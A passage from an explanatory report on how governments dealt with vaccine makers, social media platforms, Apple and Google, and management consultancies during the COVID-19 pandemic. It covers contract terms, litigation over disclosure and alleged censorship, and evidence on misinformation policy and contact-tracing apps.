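Routing contracts through a third party, ATI, made them hard to find. When NPR (2020) asked the health department for its $1.6 billion contract with Novavax, the department replied that it had "no records" of one. Members of Congress drafting a bill to track pandemic spending did not know that some of the largest contracts went through a third party. NPR reported that more than $6 billion had gone through ATI by late September, under agreements that did not have to include the usual protections for taxpayers.

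Flexible rules and an existing group of suppliers probably saved time, but the health department could have kept a copy of a $1.6 billion contract without causing delays.

### Moderna and Pfizer

Moderna had never brought a product to market. Government scientists helped design its vaccine, and by August 2020 the company was on track to receive up to $2.5 billion in federal money for development and supply. Without public money, it would have struggled to build enough capacity in time.

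Pfizer could pay for its own trials and factories and took no American development money, although its partner BioNTech received a grant from the German government. In July 2020 the United States ordered 100 million doses from Pfizer for $1.95 billion, or $19.50 each, with an option on up to 500 million more. The government would pay only if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed use of the vaccine. Under the other Warp Speed agreements, it paid for doses regardless, according to NPR. Quartz's *What we don't know about Pfizer's Operation Warp Speed deal* argues that it is harder for Warp Speed to claim credit for Pfizer's success because it agreed to buy a finished product rather than invest in its development.

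Pfizer charged about $20 a dose, while the government agreed to pay J&J $10, but the gap is smaller than it looks because Pfizer carried the risk of failure itself. If J&J's vaccine had a 50 percent chance of success and the government paid either way, each usable J&J dose cost $20 on average, about the same as Pfizer's.

The government had less control over Pfizer in return. By the time Pfizer announced in November 2020 that its vaccine was 95 percent effective, it had promised much of its early output to other countries. American officials had reportedly turned down offers of more doses that summer. In December they bought a second 100 million doses and agreed to help Pfizer get scarce materials through priority-rated orders, which suppliers must fill before others.

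### Moncef Slaoui's contract and shares

Warp Speed's chief adviser, Moncef Slaoui, had led GSK's vaccine business and sat on Moderna's board until May 2020. Federal officials normally have to disclose their finances and sell holdings related to their work. Slaoui said he would not take the job on those terms, so the administration treated him as a contractor, according to ProPublica's *Trump's Vaccine Czar Refuses to Give Up Stock in Drug Company*. *Warren, Blumenthal, Jayapal Obtain and Release Troubling New Information* (2020), from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, revealed that he worked for $1 through a consulting firm, Advanced Decision Vectors.

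Slaoui left Moderna's board and agreed to sell $12 million of stock, but he kept GSK shares worth about $10 million. "I won't leave those shares because that's my retirement," he said. GSK and Sanofi then won a $2.1 billion deal for 100 million doses. FDAnews' *Coronavirus Subcommittee Seeks Answers on Warp Speed Conflicts of Interests* reported that a House subcommittee also asked about two former Pfizer executives hired by the same consulting firm.

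Slaoui told NPR that he had accepted the role because he was committed to public health and that he had always held himself to the highest ethical standards. Government ethics officers approved the arrangement. According to The Independent's *'Operation Warp Speed'*, the health department inspector general's office said it could not call the decision unreasonable, because the main alternative, a temporary post as a special government employee, was too short for the work.

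In 2008 the government waived its ethics rules so that Paulson could deal with Goldman Sachs. For Slaoui, it chose a type of contract the rules didn't cover. This was arguably worse, because a waiver at least records the conflict and the reasons for accepting it. Most people with his knowledge would have had ties to a vaccine maker, but the government could have required public disclosure whatever his formal status. There is little evidence that the shares affected his advice. GSK and Sanofi's vaccine was delayed after it produced a weak immune response in older adults, but some disappointments are to be expected when a program backs several technologies.

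### What three buyers agreed to

The European Commission, the executive body of the European Union (EU), negotiated for all 27 member states. The EU began its vaccine strategy in June 2020, later than the United States and Britain, and by the end of 2021 it had contracts worth €71 billion for up to 4.6 billion doses, according to the European Court of Auditors' *EU COVID-19 vaccine procurement* (2022). South Africa bought its own vaccines with much less money and made most of its deals even later.

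| Term | United States | European Union | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer's price per dose | $19.50 in the first order | €15.50 at first, €19.50 in 2021, both as reported | $10 |
| If the vaccine failed | Pfizer would get nothing, other makers would still get paid | Advance payments partly at risk | Some down-payments not refundable |
| Delivery | Priority access | No priority access in the first eight agreements, penalties in later ones | No penalty for late doses |
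| Injury claims | Makers immune from most lawsuits | Makers liable, governments reimburse them | Government bears most of the liability |
| Publication | Redacted contracts from autumn 2020 | Heavily redacted contracts | Full contracts after a 2023 judgment |

### Price

The EU tried to keep the prices it paid for vaccines secret, but a Belgian minister briefly posted them on Twitter in December 2020. The list showed a price of €1.78 for AstraZeneca's vaccine and $8.50 for J&J's.

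South Africa bought the AstraZeneca vaccine from the Serum Institute of India, which made it under license, for a little over $5 a dose. Devex's *Big Pharma 'bullying' exposed in South African COVID-19 contracts* reported that this was about two and a half times the European price. The contracts put J&J's price at $10, about 18 percent above the EU's. The Health Justice Initiative (2023), the South African campaign group that sued to obtain the contracts, says J&J's non-profit price may have been around $7.50. According to Medical Brief, J&J replied that $7.50 was the final price it charged everyone, including South Africa. The Health Justice Initiative could not tell from the contracts whether South Africa had received a refund.

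Pfizer charged South Africa about half what it charged the United States, but 48 percent more than the $6.75 it reportedly charged the African Union. South Africa got its worst deal on the AstraZeneca vaccine, which was meant to be cheap. Its negotiators had few ways to find out what other countries were paying.

Prices did not necessarily fall as the emergency eased. In June 2022 the United States agreed to pay Pfizer $3.2 billion for 105 million doses of an updated vaccine, about $30 each. By then Moderna was the only other large supplier of that type of vaccine.

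### Delivery

A promised delivery date gives a government little protection if the firm faces no penalty for missing it. The EU learned this from AstraZeneca, which agreed in August 2020 to use its "best reasonable efforts" to supply 300 million doses. In early 2021, production problems led the company to deliver far fewer doses to the EU than planned, while it continued to supply Britain.

The European Commission sued in Brussels that April and asked for 120 million doses by the end of June. The judge ordered 50 million more by late September, with a penalty of €10 for each late dose. The judge also found that AstraZeneca should have used its British factories to supply the EU. Both sides claimed victory. They settled in September, when AstraZeneca promised the remaining 200 million doses by March 2022. By then the EU had plenty of vaccine from other companies and needed AstraZeneca's much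 less than it had in February.

The European Court of Auditors found that American and British contracts gave those governments priority, but none of the EU's first eight agreements did. The European Commission also signed most of its contracts before it fully analyzed how companies would produce the doses. A firm that promises the same early doses to several buyers will first serve the one with the strongest claim, and a buyer that hasn't studied the firm's factories may not notice that they can't fill every order.

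South Africa had even less protection. Companies faced no penalties for late deliveries, and Pfizer apparently rejected every attempt to hold it responsible for late or incomplete ones, according to Devex's *How Big Pharma kept COVID-19 vaccine negotiations in South Africa secret*.

### Injury claims and immunity

A vaccine that is safe for nearly everyone can still injure some people when hundreds of millions take it. Companies had compressed their trials at governments' urging and wanted protection from lawsuits before they would sell.

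In the United States, the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act of 2005 already let the health secretary protect the makers of emergency medicines from injury claims, except those involving willful misconduct. Injured people can apply to a federal compensation fund, but by 2025 it had paid only a few dozen of more than 10,000 COVID-19 claims.

EU law kept companies liable for defective products, but the contracts included indemnity clauses, in which member states promised to bear the cost. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Commission did not grant the public sufficiently broad access* (2026) explains that these clauses only settle how states reimburse companies that a court has found liable. Injured Europeans could still sue the manufacturer, which injured Americans usually couldn't do. The EU and the United States got the same vaccines, which suggests that companies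 needed protection from the cost of claims but not necessarily immunity from them. The EU approach may have taken longer to negotiate, since liability was reportedly a sticking point in its talks with Pfizer.

### State property as security

An indemnity protects a company only if the government is willing to pay. In early 2021 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British news organization, reported that Pfizer had asked some Latin American governments to put up state property as security against future legal costs. Officials said the request covered embassy buildings and military bases. South Africa's health minister, Zweli Mkhize, objected to a similar clause, and Pfizer dropped it before South Africa signed for 30 million doses, according to the Bureau's *Pfizer backs down over "unreasonable" terms in South Africa vaccine deal* (2021). But Mkhize had to accept down payments to Pfizer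 and J&J that were not refundable under any circumstances.

Pfizer denied any interest in such property. Later that year, the consumer group Public Citizen analyzed leaked contracts in which governments waived some of their legal immunity. A Pfizer spokesperson then said the company had not interfered with any country's diplomatic, military or culturally significant assets and had no intention of doing so.

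That answer did not cover a state's commercial income, which Pfizer later tried to seize. Poland stopped accepting vaccines in 2022, Romania later did the same, and Pfizer sued both for payment in 2023. Poland cited the changed pandemic, the war in Ukraine and a possible abuse of Pfizer's dominant position. A Brussels court rejected these arguments in April 2026, SigmaLive's *Covid-19* reported. The court ordered Poland to take and pay for €1.3 billion of doses, and Romania €600 million. Poland's share was about 64 million doses, or roughly €20 each, close to the reported price that the EU had kept secret.

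In July 2026 Pfizer froze the fees that airlines owed Poland's air-traffic control agency. These fees provide about 80 percent of the agency's revenue and reach it through a European body in Brussels. The government promised to keep the agency funded. The agency argued that it had no part in the dispute, and on November 12 a Belgian court overturned the seizure, according to Notes from Poland's *Belgian court overturns seizure of Polish air-traffic agency's funds* (2026). Poland has also appealed the main judgment and wants the court to suspend payment in the meantime, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Batalia Pfizera z Polską o 64 mln szczepionek trwa. Jak wygląda sytuacja?* (2026). Romania's air-traffic authority is fighting a similar seizure.

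In 2021 governments feared losing property over hypothetical injury claims, whereas in 2026 Pfizer was enforcing a judgment for an unpaid bill. Still, Mkhize had good reason to read the clause carefully, because a company owed money by a state will look for assets it can seize, and a broad waiver of immunity leaves fewer of them protected.

### Patents

When the US government pays for research, it usually keeps the right to "march in," which lets it license an invention to other manufacturers if the inventor does not make it reasonably available. Contracts called "other transaction agreements" do not have to include this right. Experts told NPR that Pfizer's contract excluded almost all government rights to the company's inventions and had the weakest taxpayer protections of any Warp Speed contract released by then. J&J's $1 billion agreement lacked the customary protection against price-gouging,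 according to *Some Operation Warp Speed 3rd-party contracts lack consumer protections, HHS release shows* in Becker's Hospital Review.

Pfizer had a reasonable case against march-in rights, because the government had not paid to develop its vaccine. The case is weaker for companies that took development money. March-in rights may also matter less than critics suggest. No federal agency had used them in the forty years before the pandemic, and another law already allowed the government to use any patent if it paid reasonable compensation. A second manufacturer would also have needed Pfizer's production methods, which patents only partly describe. The rights would have been useful mainly as a threat if Pfizer had raised its price sharply or failed to deliver.

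### Limits on donation and export

Some of South Africa's vaccine contracts barred the government from donating doses or banning exports without the manufacturer's permission. These terms mattered in 2021, when J&J sent Europe millions of doses that had been bottled in a South African factory, even though South Africa had received only a small part of its own order.

American contracts also restricted the use of doses abroad, partly because the immunity law did not protect manufacturers in foreign courts. That concern is legitimate, but companies could instead require the receiving country to indemnify them. A ban on resale also helps a company charge different prices in different countries, since a country paying a low price might otherwise resell to one charged more. This can benefit poor countries if they get the lower price. A ban on donations is harder to defend, because giving away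 surplus doses does not undercut anyone.

### Lawsuits over secret contracts

Members of the European Parliament and private citizens asked for the EU's COVID-19 vaccine contracts in 2021 and received copies with many passages blacked out. They sued, and on July 17, 2024, the EU's General Court ruled that the European Commission had withheld too much. The disputed passages included indemnity clauses and the names of the negotiators, who had signed declarations that they had no conflicts of interest. JURIST's *EU court orders increased transparency in COVID-19 vaccine contracts* (2024) put the value of the contracts at €2.7 billion.

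The European Commission defended itself partly by saying that breaking the contracts' confidentiality requirements could have led to damages claims at taxpayers' expense. This may have been true in 2021, but the Commission had agreed to those requirements itself. It also said it had given the European Parliament full information.

The European Commission appealed, and in June 2026 an adviser to the EU's highest court recommended rejecting the appeal. Rantos (2026), in *Commission v Auken and Others and Commission v Courtois and Others*, agreed with the General Court that the public cannot check whether negotiators were impartial without knowing who they were, and that the Commission had not shown that publishing the indemnity clauses would encourage more claims against the companies. His opinion does not bind the judges, who had not yet ruled.

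In a separate case, the *New York Times* asked the European Commission for text messages that its president, Ursula von der Leyen, had exchanged with Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, during talks over the EU's largest vaccine contract. The Commission said it did not have them. In May 2025 the General Court ruled that the Commission had given no credible reason for refusing the request. The Commission did not appeal, according to Reuters' *Commission appeal in COVID vaccine contract case should be dismissed*. But von der Leyen has said she no longer has the texts, so nobody outside the talks can now tell whether they contained anything important.

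South Africa's courts went furthest in requiring disclosure. In August 2023 a judge ordered the health department to release every record that the Health Justice Initiative had requested, and held that the duty to disclose applies even in an emergency (Petrie-Flom Center, 2023). The department released the contracts without redactions. Later releases covered the negotiations and showed that Moderna would not even let the government say that talks were taking place.

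South Africa's contracts covered $734 million of vaccines, $94 million of which was not fully refundable (Pikoli, 2023, *Covid-19 contracts reveal that Big Pharma 'bullied' SA while securing vaccines*). By the time the public learned this, the government could not renegotiate.

### Was speed worth the price?

Defenders of the contracts argue that a faster vaccine was worth far more than any government could have saved by bargaining, and the estimated number of deaths prevented supports them. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson et al., 2022) used a model of the epidemic in 185 countries to estimate that vaccination prevented 14.4 million deaths from COVID-19 in its first year, or 19.8 million counting all excess deaths.

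*Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply* (Castillo et al., 2021) estimated that capacity to vaccinate 3 billion people a year was worth $17.4 trillion to the world, or about $5,800 per course. A two-dose course of Pfizer's vaccine cost the United States $39. If paying twice as much had brought supply forward enough to capture another 1 percent of that value, the government would have spent an extra $39 per person for a gain of $58.

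These estimates strongly support paying to build factories early. They provide weaker support for the contracts as a whole, because they measure the value of the vaccines rather than the contribution of each contract term. A higher price brings vaccines sooner only if the company uses the money to make more of them, or would not have taken part for less. If production is already fixed, a country that offers more gets doses earlier and saves lives at the expense of another country that has to wait longer. Much of the competition between governments in early 2021 was probably over a fixed supply.

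Secrecy made it harder for buyers to tell which kind of deal they were making, because a buyer who doesn't know what others have paid cannot easily judge whether a firm's "final offer" is final. In the bargaining model, a government that overestimates how well a firm could do without a deal concedes more than it needs to. Georg Neumann of the Open Contracting Partnership, which campaigns for public contracts, thought that publishing other countries' contracts had helped South Africa get rid of the sovereign-assets clause. Bad publicity may have mattered as much, but that also depended on people finding out about the clause.

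Publishing prices can raise them, though. When Denmark's competition authority published concrete firms' prices in the 1990s, they rose by 15 to 20 percent within a year, apparently because the firms could now see each other's discounts. Drug companies also say that they can offer poor countries lower prices only if rich ones can't demand the same. South Africa's Pfizer contract fits this argument, but its AstraZeneca purchase doesn't, because it paid more than the EU did. Neither argument justifies hiding the clauses on indemnity, delivery and donation, from which a competitor could learn little about a firm's costs.

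### Which terms speed required

Paying for manufacturing before approval saved time, since doses were ready when the FDA authorized the first vaccines in December 2020. Backing several vaccines at once also saved time. Companies also needed some protection from injury claims, because without it they would probably have waited for longer trials.

Delivery terms are less clear-cut. In the summer of 2020 nobody knew how much vaccine a new factory would produce, and a large fine for missing a target might have led companies to promise less. A government can instead encourage a firm to hurry by paying on delivery, as the United States did with Pfizer. It can also ask for a fixed place in the delivery queue, which doesn't burden the company if production goes well. The EU obtained stronger terms in 2021, including penalties, but it had more alternatives by then, so companies might not have accepted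 the same terms a year earlier.

To get vaccines quickly, governments did not need to give up patent rights on research they had paid for. Moderna's development contract with BARDA kept the usual patent clause, and the FDA authorized its vaccine only a week after Pfizer's. Nor did governments need to make long commitments to buy fixed quantities. Pfizer needed orders in 2020 to justify building factories, but it had factories and a proven product by 2021, when the EU signed the contract that Poland later broke. A fee for cancelling doses could have covered Pfizer's costs.

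Keeping the contract terms secret after signing saved no time, though confidentiality during negotiations may have saved a few days of public argument. In South Africa, the continued secrecy kept voters and parliament from seeing the contracts until more than two years after the first vaccines arrived.

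## Social media and phone platforms in the pandemic

Once governments had bought vaccines, they had to persuade people to take them, and many people got their vaccine news from Facebook, YouTube and Twitter. Health agencies had the medical authority to judge claims about the virus, but the platforms had the audience, the tools for removing or hiding posts, and the data on what people saw. According to a court order described in *Biden-Era Social Media Censorship Lawsuit Ends* (McFarland, 2026), Wyoming's health department couldn't get its own messages through Facebook's algorithms.

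Apple and Google controlled the software on nearly every smartphone. This mattered when governments wanted phones to record who had been near an infected person.

### How agencies and platforms worked together

Facebook had been removing false health claims since 2018, including claims about the polio vaccine in Pakistan. It began deleting posts about false COVID-19 cures in January 2020, and Twitter and YouTube started applying their own rules to pandemic content that spring. The opinions in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) describe in detail what followed.

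Facebook approached the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in early 2020 for reliable information to post. From 2021 the CDC met several platforms, told them which false claims were spreading, and flagged examples. The platforms often asked it to check specific claims. In November 2021 Facebook worked with the CDC to expand its list of banned claims, adding the claim that the COVID-19 vaccine was unsafe for children. The platforms decided whether to delete a post, attach a warning, show it to fewer people, or suspend the account.

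The White House wanted to know how many people saw misleading posts, but only the platforms had that data. In March 2021 the *Washington Post* reported that Facebook was studying whether skeptical posts discouraged vaccination. Rob Flaherty, the White House director of digital strategy, emailed the company with the subject line "You are hiding the ball." Facebook later sent monthly reports on the 100 leading vaccine posts in the United States. Officials had faced a similar problem in 2010, when they needed video from BP to measure the company's oil leak.

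Some officials went further and engaged in jawboning, informal government pressure on a private firm to do something the law does not require. Andy Slavitt, a White House adviser, told Facebook, "Internally we have been considering our options on what to do about it." In April, Facebook demoted a Tucker Carlson video about the Johnson & Johnson vaccine but said it did not qualify for removal. Flaherty replied that "last time we did this dance, it ended in an insurrection." In May, the White House press secretary called on platforms to stop amplifying untrustworthy content and, in the same answer, mentioned the president's support for antitrust enforcement.

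The pressure peaked in July 2021, when Surgeon General Vivek Murthy issued an advisory on health misinformation and President Joe Biden said platforms were "killing people." Facebook asked officials how to "get back to a good place" with the White House and tightened its rules in August. On several other occasions, officials flagged a post and the platform replied that the post did not break its rules.

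Facebook had a lot to lose from a bad relationship with Washington. It relied on Section 230, a law that protects platforms from liability for what users post. It also faced possible antitrust cases and needed American diplomats to settle a dispute with the EU over moving data across the Atlantic. Its position was more like Wells Fargo's in 2008 than that of HSBC, whose profits depended much less on the government that was asking for help.

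### The lawsuit and the lower courts

Missouri and Louisiana sued dozens of federal officials in May 2022, and five social media users joined them that August. Three of the users were doctors who had questioned lockdowns or vaccine mandates, one ran a news website, and one, Jill Hines, campaigned against mandates in Louisiana. The plaintiffs argued that officials had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by making private companies suppress lawful posts.

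On July 4, 2023, Judge Terry Doughty sided with the plaintiffs and barred several agencies from urging platforms in any way to remove protected speech. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, narrowed his order that September (Reason, 2023). The court asked whether officials had coerced the platforms, by suggesting that punishment would follow a refusal, or had "significantly encouraged" them, by taking an active and meaningful part in their decisions. After a rehearing, the court replaced its September opinion with *State of Missouri v. Biden* (2023), which added CISA, a cybersecurity agency, to the order.

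| Officials | What they did | Fifth Circuit's view |
|---|---|---|
| White House and Surgeon General | Pressed platforms over vaccine posts, asked for data | Probably coerced and significantly encouraged |
| FBI | Warned of false voting information and foreign campaigns | Probably coerced and significantly encouraged |
| CDC | Checked facts, flagged examples | Probably significantly encouraged |
| CISA | Forwarded other people's reports of false election claims | Probably significantly encouraged |
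| State Department | Described foreign actors' methods | No violation shown so far |

### The Supreme Court's ruling on standing

On June 26, 2024, the Supreme Court reversed 6–3 without deciding whether officials had violated the First Amendment. Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion dealt only with standing, which requires people who sue to face a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. Because the plaintiffs wanted an order about future conduct, they had to show a substantial risk that a platform would soon restrict one of them in response to one of these officials' actions.

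Barrett found the plaintiffs' evidence of causation weak. Platforms had first restricted all three doctors in 2020, before the White House or the CDC contacted the companies involved. The doctors complained about Twitter and LinkedIn but relied on the White House's messages to Facebook, and nothing showed that the White House had contacted LinkedIn. Hines had the best case, since Facebook had restricted her for posts on subjects similar to those the CDC had flagged. But Facebook had begun limiting her pages in October 2020, and officials had mostly stopped pressing the company by the time she sued. An order against the officials would also have left Facebook free to keep its rules.

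Barrett added that many of Doughty's factual findings appeared to be clearly wrong. For example, Doughty had written that Twitter set up a "streamlined process for censorship requests" from the White House, but the emails he cited concerned a fake account in the name of Biden's granddaughter.

Justice Samuel Alito, joined by two colleagues, dissented. He thought Hines plainly had standing, because Facebook's rules governed all its restrictions and the White House had pushed the company to tighten them. In 2019 the Court had let New York challenge a census question because it would predictably stop some households from replying, and had not required the state to identify them. Alito saw no reason to require more proof from Hines. He also argued that a threat remains in effect after officials stop repeating it. On the First Amendment claim, he considered the officials' power, their words and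 Facebook's reaction, and concluded that all three pointed to coercion.

The two opinions conflict on the timing of one important change. Barrett cited Facebook's expansion of its rules in early February 2021 as evidence that the company acted independently, because it came before White House officials contacted the company. Alito cited internal documents published by a House committee, which attributed a decision that month to remove claims that the virus came from a laboratory to "tense conversations with the new Administration." If the documents are right, at least one rule changed under pressure, and Facebook later reversed it. The virus's origin was still an open question, so the episode also shows a drawback of basing moderation rules on the official view.

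### The 2026 consent decree

The case returned to Doughty after the Fifth Circuit issued *State of Missouri v. Biden* (2024) in August. In November he let the plaintiffs seek more evidence about standing. President Donald Trump took office on January 20, 2025, and signed an order that day accusing the previous administration of censorship. The search for evidence stopped two weeks later. Two of the doctors, Jay Bhattacharya and Martin Kulldorff, eventually left the case because they had taken jobs in the health department they were suing.

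The remaining plaintiffs and the government signed a settlement on March 23, 2026, and Doughty approved it two days later. The *Consent Decree*, issued by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana, lasts ten years. It bars the Surgeon General, the CDC and CISA from threatening to punish five platforms for leaving up protected speech, or from directing or vetoing their moderation decisions. It covers only the plaintiffs' own posts. Officials can still give platforms information and call posts false. If they break the agreement, they have fifteen business days to correct the violation, after which the court can do little more than order them to retract a statement.

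The decree does not bind the White House or the FBI, although the Fifth Circuit had thought both probably coerced the platforms. In *Schmitt Celebrates Historic First Amendment Victory in Landmark Missouri V. Biden Case* (2026), Sen. Eric Schmitt's office announced that the settlement "concludes" that the government censored Americans. But under the text of the agreement, nobody may treat it as an admission.

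In *What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do—and Don't—Establish*, DiResta (2026) argues that the agreement proves little because by then the government shared the plaintiffs' aims and wanted to lose. She has a stake in the argument because she worked on a Stanford project that reported election rumors to platforms. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh, who advises the group that represented some of the plaintiffs, told McFarland that the agreement was a real victory for them, though not a binding precedent. He noted that a stronger precedent already existed in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court unanimously held that officials may not coerce companies they regulate into punishing someone else's speech.

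Related cases also ended without a ruling on whether the Biden administration had coerced the platforms. In April 2026 the government settled a suit by The Daily Wire, a conservative news outlet, over State Department support for firms that rated news sites. The next month the Justice Department (2026) announced a settlement in *Berenson v. Biden*. In July Masnick (2026) reported the dismissal of a separate suit against disinformation researchers.

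### Coerced censorship or lawful persuasion

People who call this censorship emphasize the government's power over the companies. A White House official who complains to Facebook speaks for a president who can support antitrust cases or changes to Section 230, so the official doesn't need to make an explicit threat. The free-speech group FIRE thought the Fifth Circuit had carefully distinguished persuasion from coercion, and agreed that officials had crossed from one into the other. The messages were also private, so the public could not judge them, and some concerned true stories. In March 2021, Facebook promised to remove groups and accounts that disproportionately promoted sensational content about vaccines, while acknowledging that users' stories were often true.

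Defenders of the Biden administration's contacts with platforms argue that officials have a duty to speak up when false claims may be killing people. The government told the Supreme Court that its staff had asked platforms for information and criticized them for failing to keep their own commitments, and that any references to consequences were brief and general. Platforms had moderated health claims before Biden took office and often refused his staff's requests. In *SCOTUS Finds No Standing for Plaintiffs in Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), EPIC welcomed the ruling because it let officials resume warning platforms about misinformation campaigns.

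The companies later gave each side some support. In August 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook's parent company, Meta, wrote to the House Judiciary Committee that senior officials had pressed his staff for months to take down some COVID-19 posts, including humor and satire. He called the pressure wrong and regretted not having said so publicly, but wrote that Meta had made its own decisions about what to remove. In September 2025 lawyers for Google's parent company told the same committee that officials had repeatedly pressed the company about posts that broke none of its rules, but that it had continued to set and enforce those rules independently. They said YouTube, which Google owns, would let people banned under its discontinued COVID-19 and election rules apply to return.

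These letters are useful evidence, but both companies wrote them to a committee whose chairman had long accused the Biden administration of censorship. The companies had reason to criticize the officials, and also to deny having obeyed them, since a platform that takes orders from a government loses users' trust. The emails from 2021 are better evidence because nobody wrote them for a committee. They suggest that the CDC mostly gave platforms ordinary advice, often at their request. The White House's messages are harder to defend, especially those that mentioned its "options."

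Administrations of both parties have used this kind of influence. Sullum (2026), in *A Lawsuit Settlement Highlights Trump's Hypocrisy on Government Meddling With Social Media*, argues that Trump's officials also pressured platforms, but to carry posts the platforms would rather reject.

### What the platforms' rules achieved

Broniatowski and colleagues (2023), in *The efficacy of Facebook's vaccine misinformation policies and architecture during the COVID-19 pandemic*, tested whether removing posts worked. They compared public pages and groups for and against vaccines, before and after Facebook began removing false claims about COVID-19 vaccines in late 2020. They used the earlier trend in likes, comments and shares to predict what these would have been without the policy.

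Facebook removed a lot of anti-vaccine material and some pro-vaccine material, but overall engagement with anti-vaccine content did not fall below the predicted level. The remaining anti-vaccine content contained more misinformation and was more politically polarized. Broniatowski and colleagues blame Facebook's design, which gives determined users several other ways to reach the same audience when Facebook closes a page. The prediction may be wrong because no earlier year included a mass vaccination campaign. Without the removals, engagement might have risen sharply.

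In *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) asked which content did the most harm. They first ran experiments with 18,725 people to measure how vaccine stories changed readers' willingness to get vaccinated. They then used human ratings and machine learning to predict the effect of 13,206 links popular on Facebook in early 2021. Finally, they combined each prediction with the number of times Facebook's roughly 233 million American users had seen the link.

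| Vaccine-skeptical links | Estimated effect on average willingness to get vaccinated |
|---|---|
| Flagged as false by fact-checkers | −0.05 percentage points |
| Not flagged | −2.28 percentage points |

A false story did more damage per view, but links flagged by fact-checkers received only 8.7 million views, about 0.3 percent of the 2.7 billion views of vaccine links. One accurate *Chicago Tribune* story, about a doctor who died two weeks after his vaccination, received nearly 55 million. Unflagged skeptical links therefore had about 46 times the total effect of flagged ones. The flagged links may have had few views partly because Facebook demoted them, so the study doesn't show that fact-checking was useless. It also measured stated intentions to get vaccinated, which may differ from what people did, and left out posts without links.

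Even so, the result casts doubt on the White House's strategy, because deleting more false posts could have changed little if so few people saw them. To have a large effect, Facebook would have had to hide accurate news about rare deaths, which is the kind of suppression that free-speech groups most fear. Officials might have used their time better by asking newspapers and platforms to say in the headline how rare such deaths were.

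### Apple and Google's exposure notification system

In the spring of 2020, governments hoped that phones could speed up contact tracing, which means finding people an infected person might have infected. Phones can use Bluetooth, a short-range radio, to estimate how close they are to each other. Britain's National Health Service (NHS) built an app with a centralized design. When a user reported symptoms, the app would send a record of the phones that had been near the user's to a central database, and the NHS would decide whom to warn. Epidemiologists could then study how the virus spread and adjust the warnings.

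The design was unreliable on iPhones because Apple limits how apps use Bluetooth when they are not open on the screen, so two locked iPhones could fail to detect each other. Only Apple could lift this restriction, which saves battery power and protects privacy, since an app that constantly broadcasts a signal can help a company or government track the phone's owner.

Apple and Google announced their own system in April 2020 and released it in May. It worked in the background on both kinds of phone, in four steps:

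- Each phone broadcasts a random code that changes every 10 to 20 minutes.
- Nearby phones store the codes they receive.
- A user who tests positive can choose to upload the keys that generated her codes.
- Other phones download the keys, look for matches, and warn their owners.

Apple and Google's exposure notification system did not record who met whom in a central database. The companies offered the system only to public health authorities, generally allowed one app per country, and barred those apps from collecting location data. A government that wanted a centralized app had to do without the system.

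Britain began testing its own contact-tracing app on the Isle of Wight in May. The government dropped it on June 18, after tests showed it detected about 75 percent of nearby Android phones but only 4 percent of iPhones. The Apple and Google system detected 99 percent of both, though officials found it poor at judging distance. Health Secretary Matt Hancock blamed Apple for refusing to change its software. France had also failed to persuade Apple to lift the software restriction, and launched a centralized app anyway. In its first three weeks, the French app had 1.9 million downloads and warned 14 people.

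Apple and Google could refuse government requests more easily than Facebook. No other supplier could offer access to nearly all phones, and neither company needed much from the British or French health ministries. European governments might have had more influence by acting together, but Germany gave up its own centralized plan in April and adopted the companies' design.

There were good reasons for that design. Hundreds of academics had warned that a central record of people's meetings could be used for surveillance. In January 2021 Singapore's government admitted that police could use its contact-tracing data in criminal investigations, despite earlier assurances that the data was only for tracing. If Apple had made an exception for Britain, it would have had trouble refusing less democratic governments.

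Critics objected that Apple and Google had settled a question of public health. Elected governments had to weigh privacy against the chance of saving lives, and voters could remove them if they chose badly. Michael Veale, a legal scholar who had helped develop a similar decentralized design for contact tracing, argued in the *Guardian* in July 2020 that the problem was the companies' control of the infrastructure, even if they had used it this time to protect privacy.

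The app that England and Wales launched in September 2020 on the companies' system seems to have worked fairly well. Wymant and colleagues (2021), in *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 app*, counted about 16.5 million regular users. Using two methods, they estimated that the app had prevented 284,000 or 594,000 infections by the end of the year. Both figures are uncertain, but they suggest that the British government lost more by spending months on an app that iPhones could not run properly than by giving up the central database.

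The objection applies more strongly to a dispute in April 2021, when England was reopening shops and outdoor dining. The government wanted to update its app to let users who tested positive choose to share a list of places where they had checked in, so that it could warn other visitors faster. Apple and Google blocked the update because their terms prohibited collecting location data, and the government released the app without the new feature.

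## Management consultancies and the loss of in-house capacity

The contact-tracing app was a small part of NHS Test and Trace, the service England launched in May 2020 to test people for COVID-19 and find their contacts. Management consultants filled a large share of the posts at the service's headquarters. Unlike vaccine makers or phone companies, consultancies mainly supply staff.

Critics think this kind of dependence reinforces itself. A government cuts its staff, has too few people when a crisis arrives, and hires consultants. The consultants learn how the new program works, then take that knowledge with them when they leave. In the next crisis officials know little more than before, so they hire again. After enough repetitions, the state can no longer do the work or supervise it. As the government's alternatives to hiring consultants get worse, the firms can demand better terms.

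Andrew Sturdy, a management professor at the University of Bristol, writes in 360info that the British government's spending on consultants rose from £700 million in 2016 to £1.2 billion in 2019–20 and £2.5 billion in 2020–21. This rise is consistent with a loss of in-house capacity, but spending would also have risen if officials had plenty of capable staff and preferred consultants.

### Extra staff and outside control

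Almost any emergency can justify surge staffing, which means hiring people temporarily for work that officials have defined and can check. Letting a firm plan the response or supervise other contractors is riskier, because the government may then have nobody who can tell whether the firm is doing well.

According to The Conversation, McKinsey called the office of Ontario's premier in March 2020 and was soon hired for C$1.6 million to set up the command structure for the province's pandemic response. Ontario's auditor general later found that political staff were leading the response instead of public health experts. She also argued that relying on consultants had caused delays and needlessly complex structures.

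### How Test and Trace began

Public Health England, the national public health agency, traced the contacts of early COVID-19 cases but stopped doing so for the general public in mid-March 2020, when there were too many cases. Sir Chris Wormald, the health department's most senior official, told the Public Accounts Committee, the parliamentary committee that examines government spending, that the department had been very good at developing tests but could not scale up as fast as it wanted (*Oral evidence*, 2021). He said it needed extra skills to create what was "essentially a retail offer to the public."

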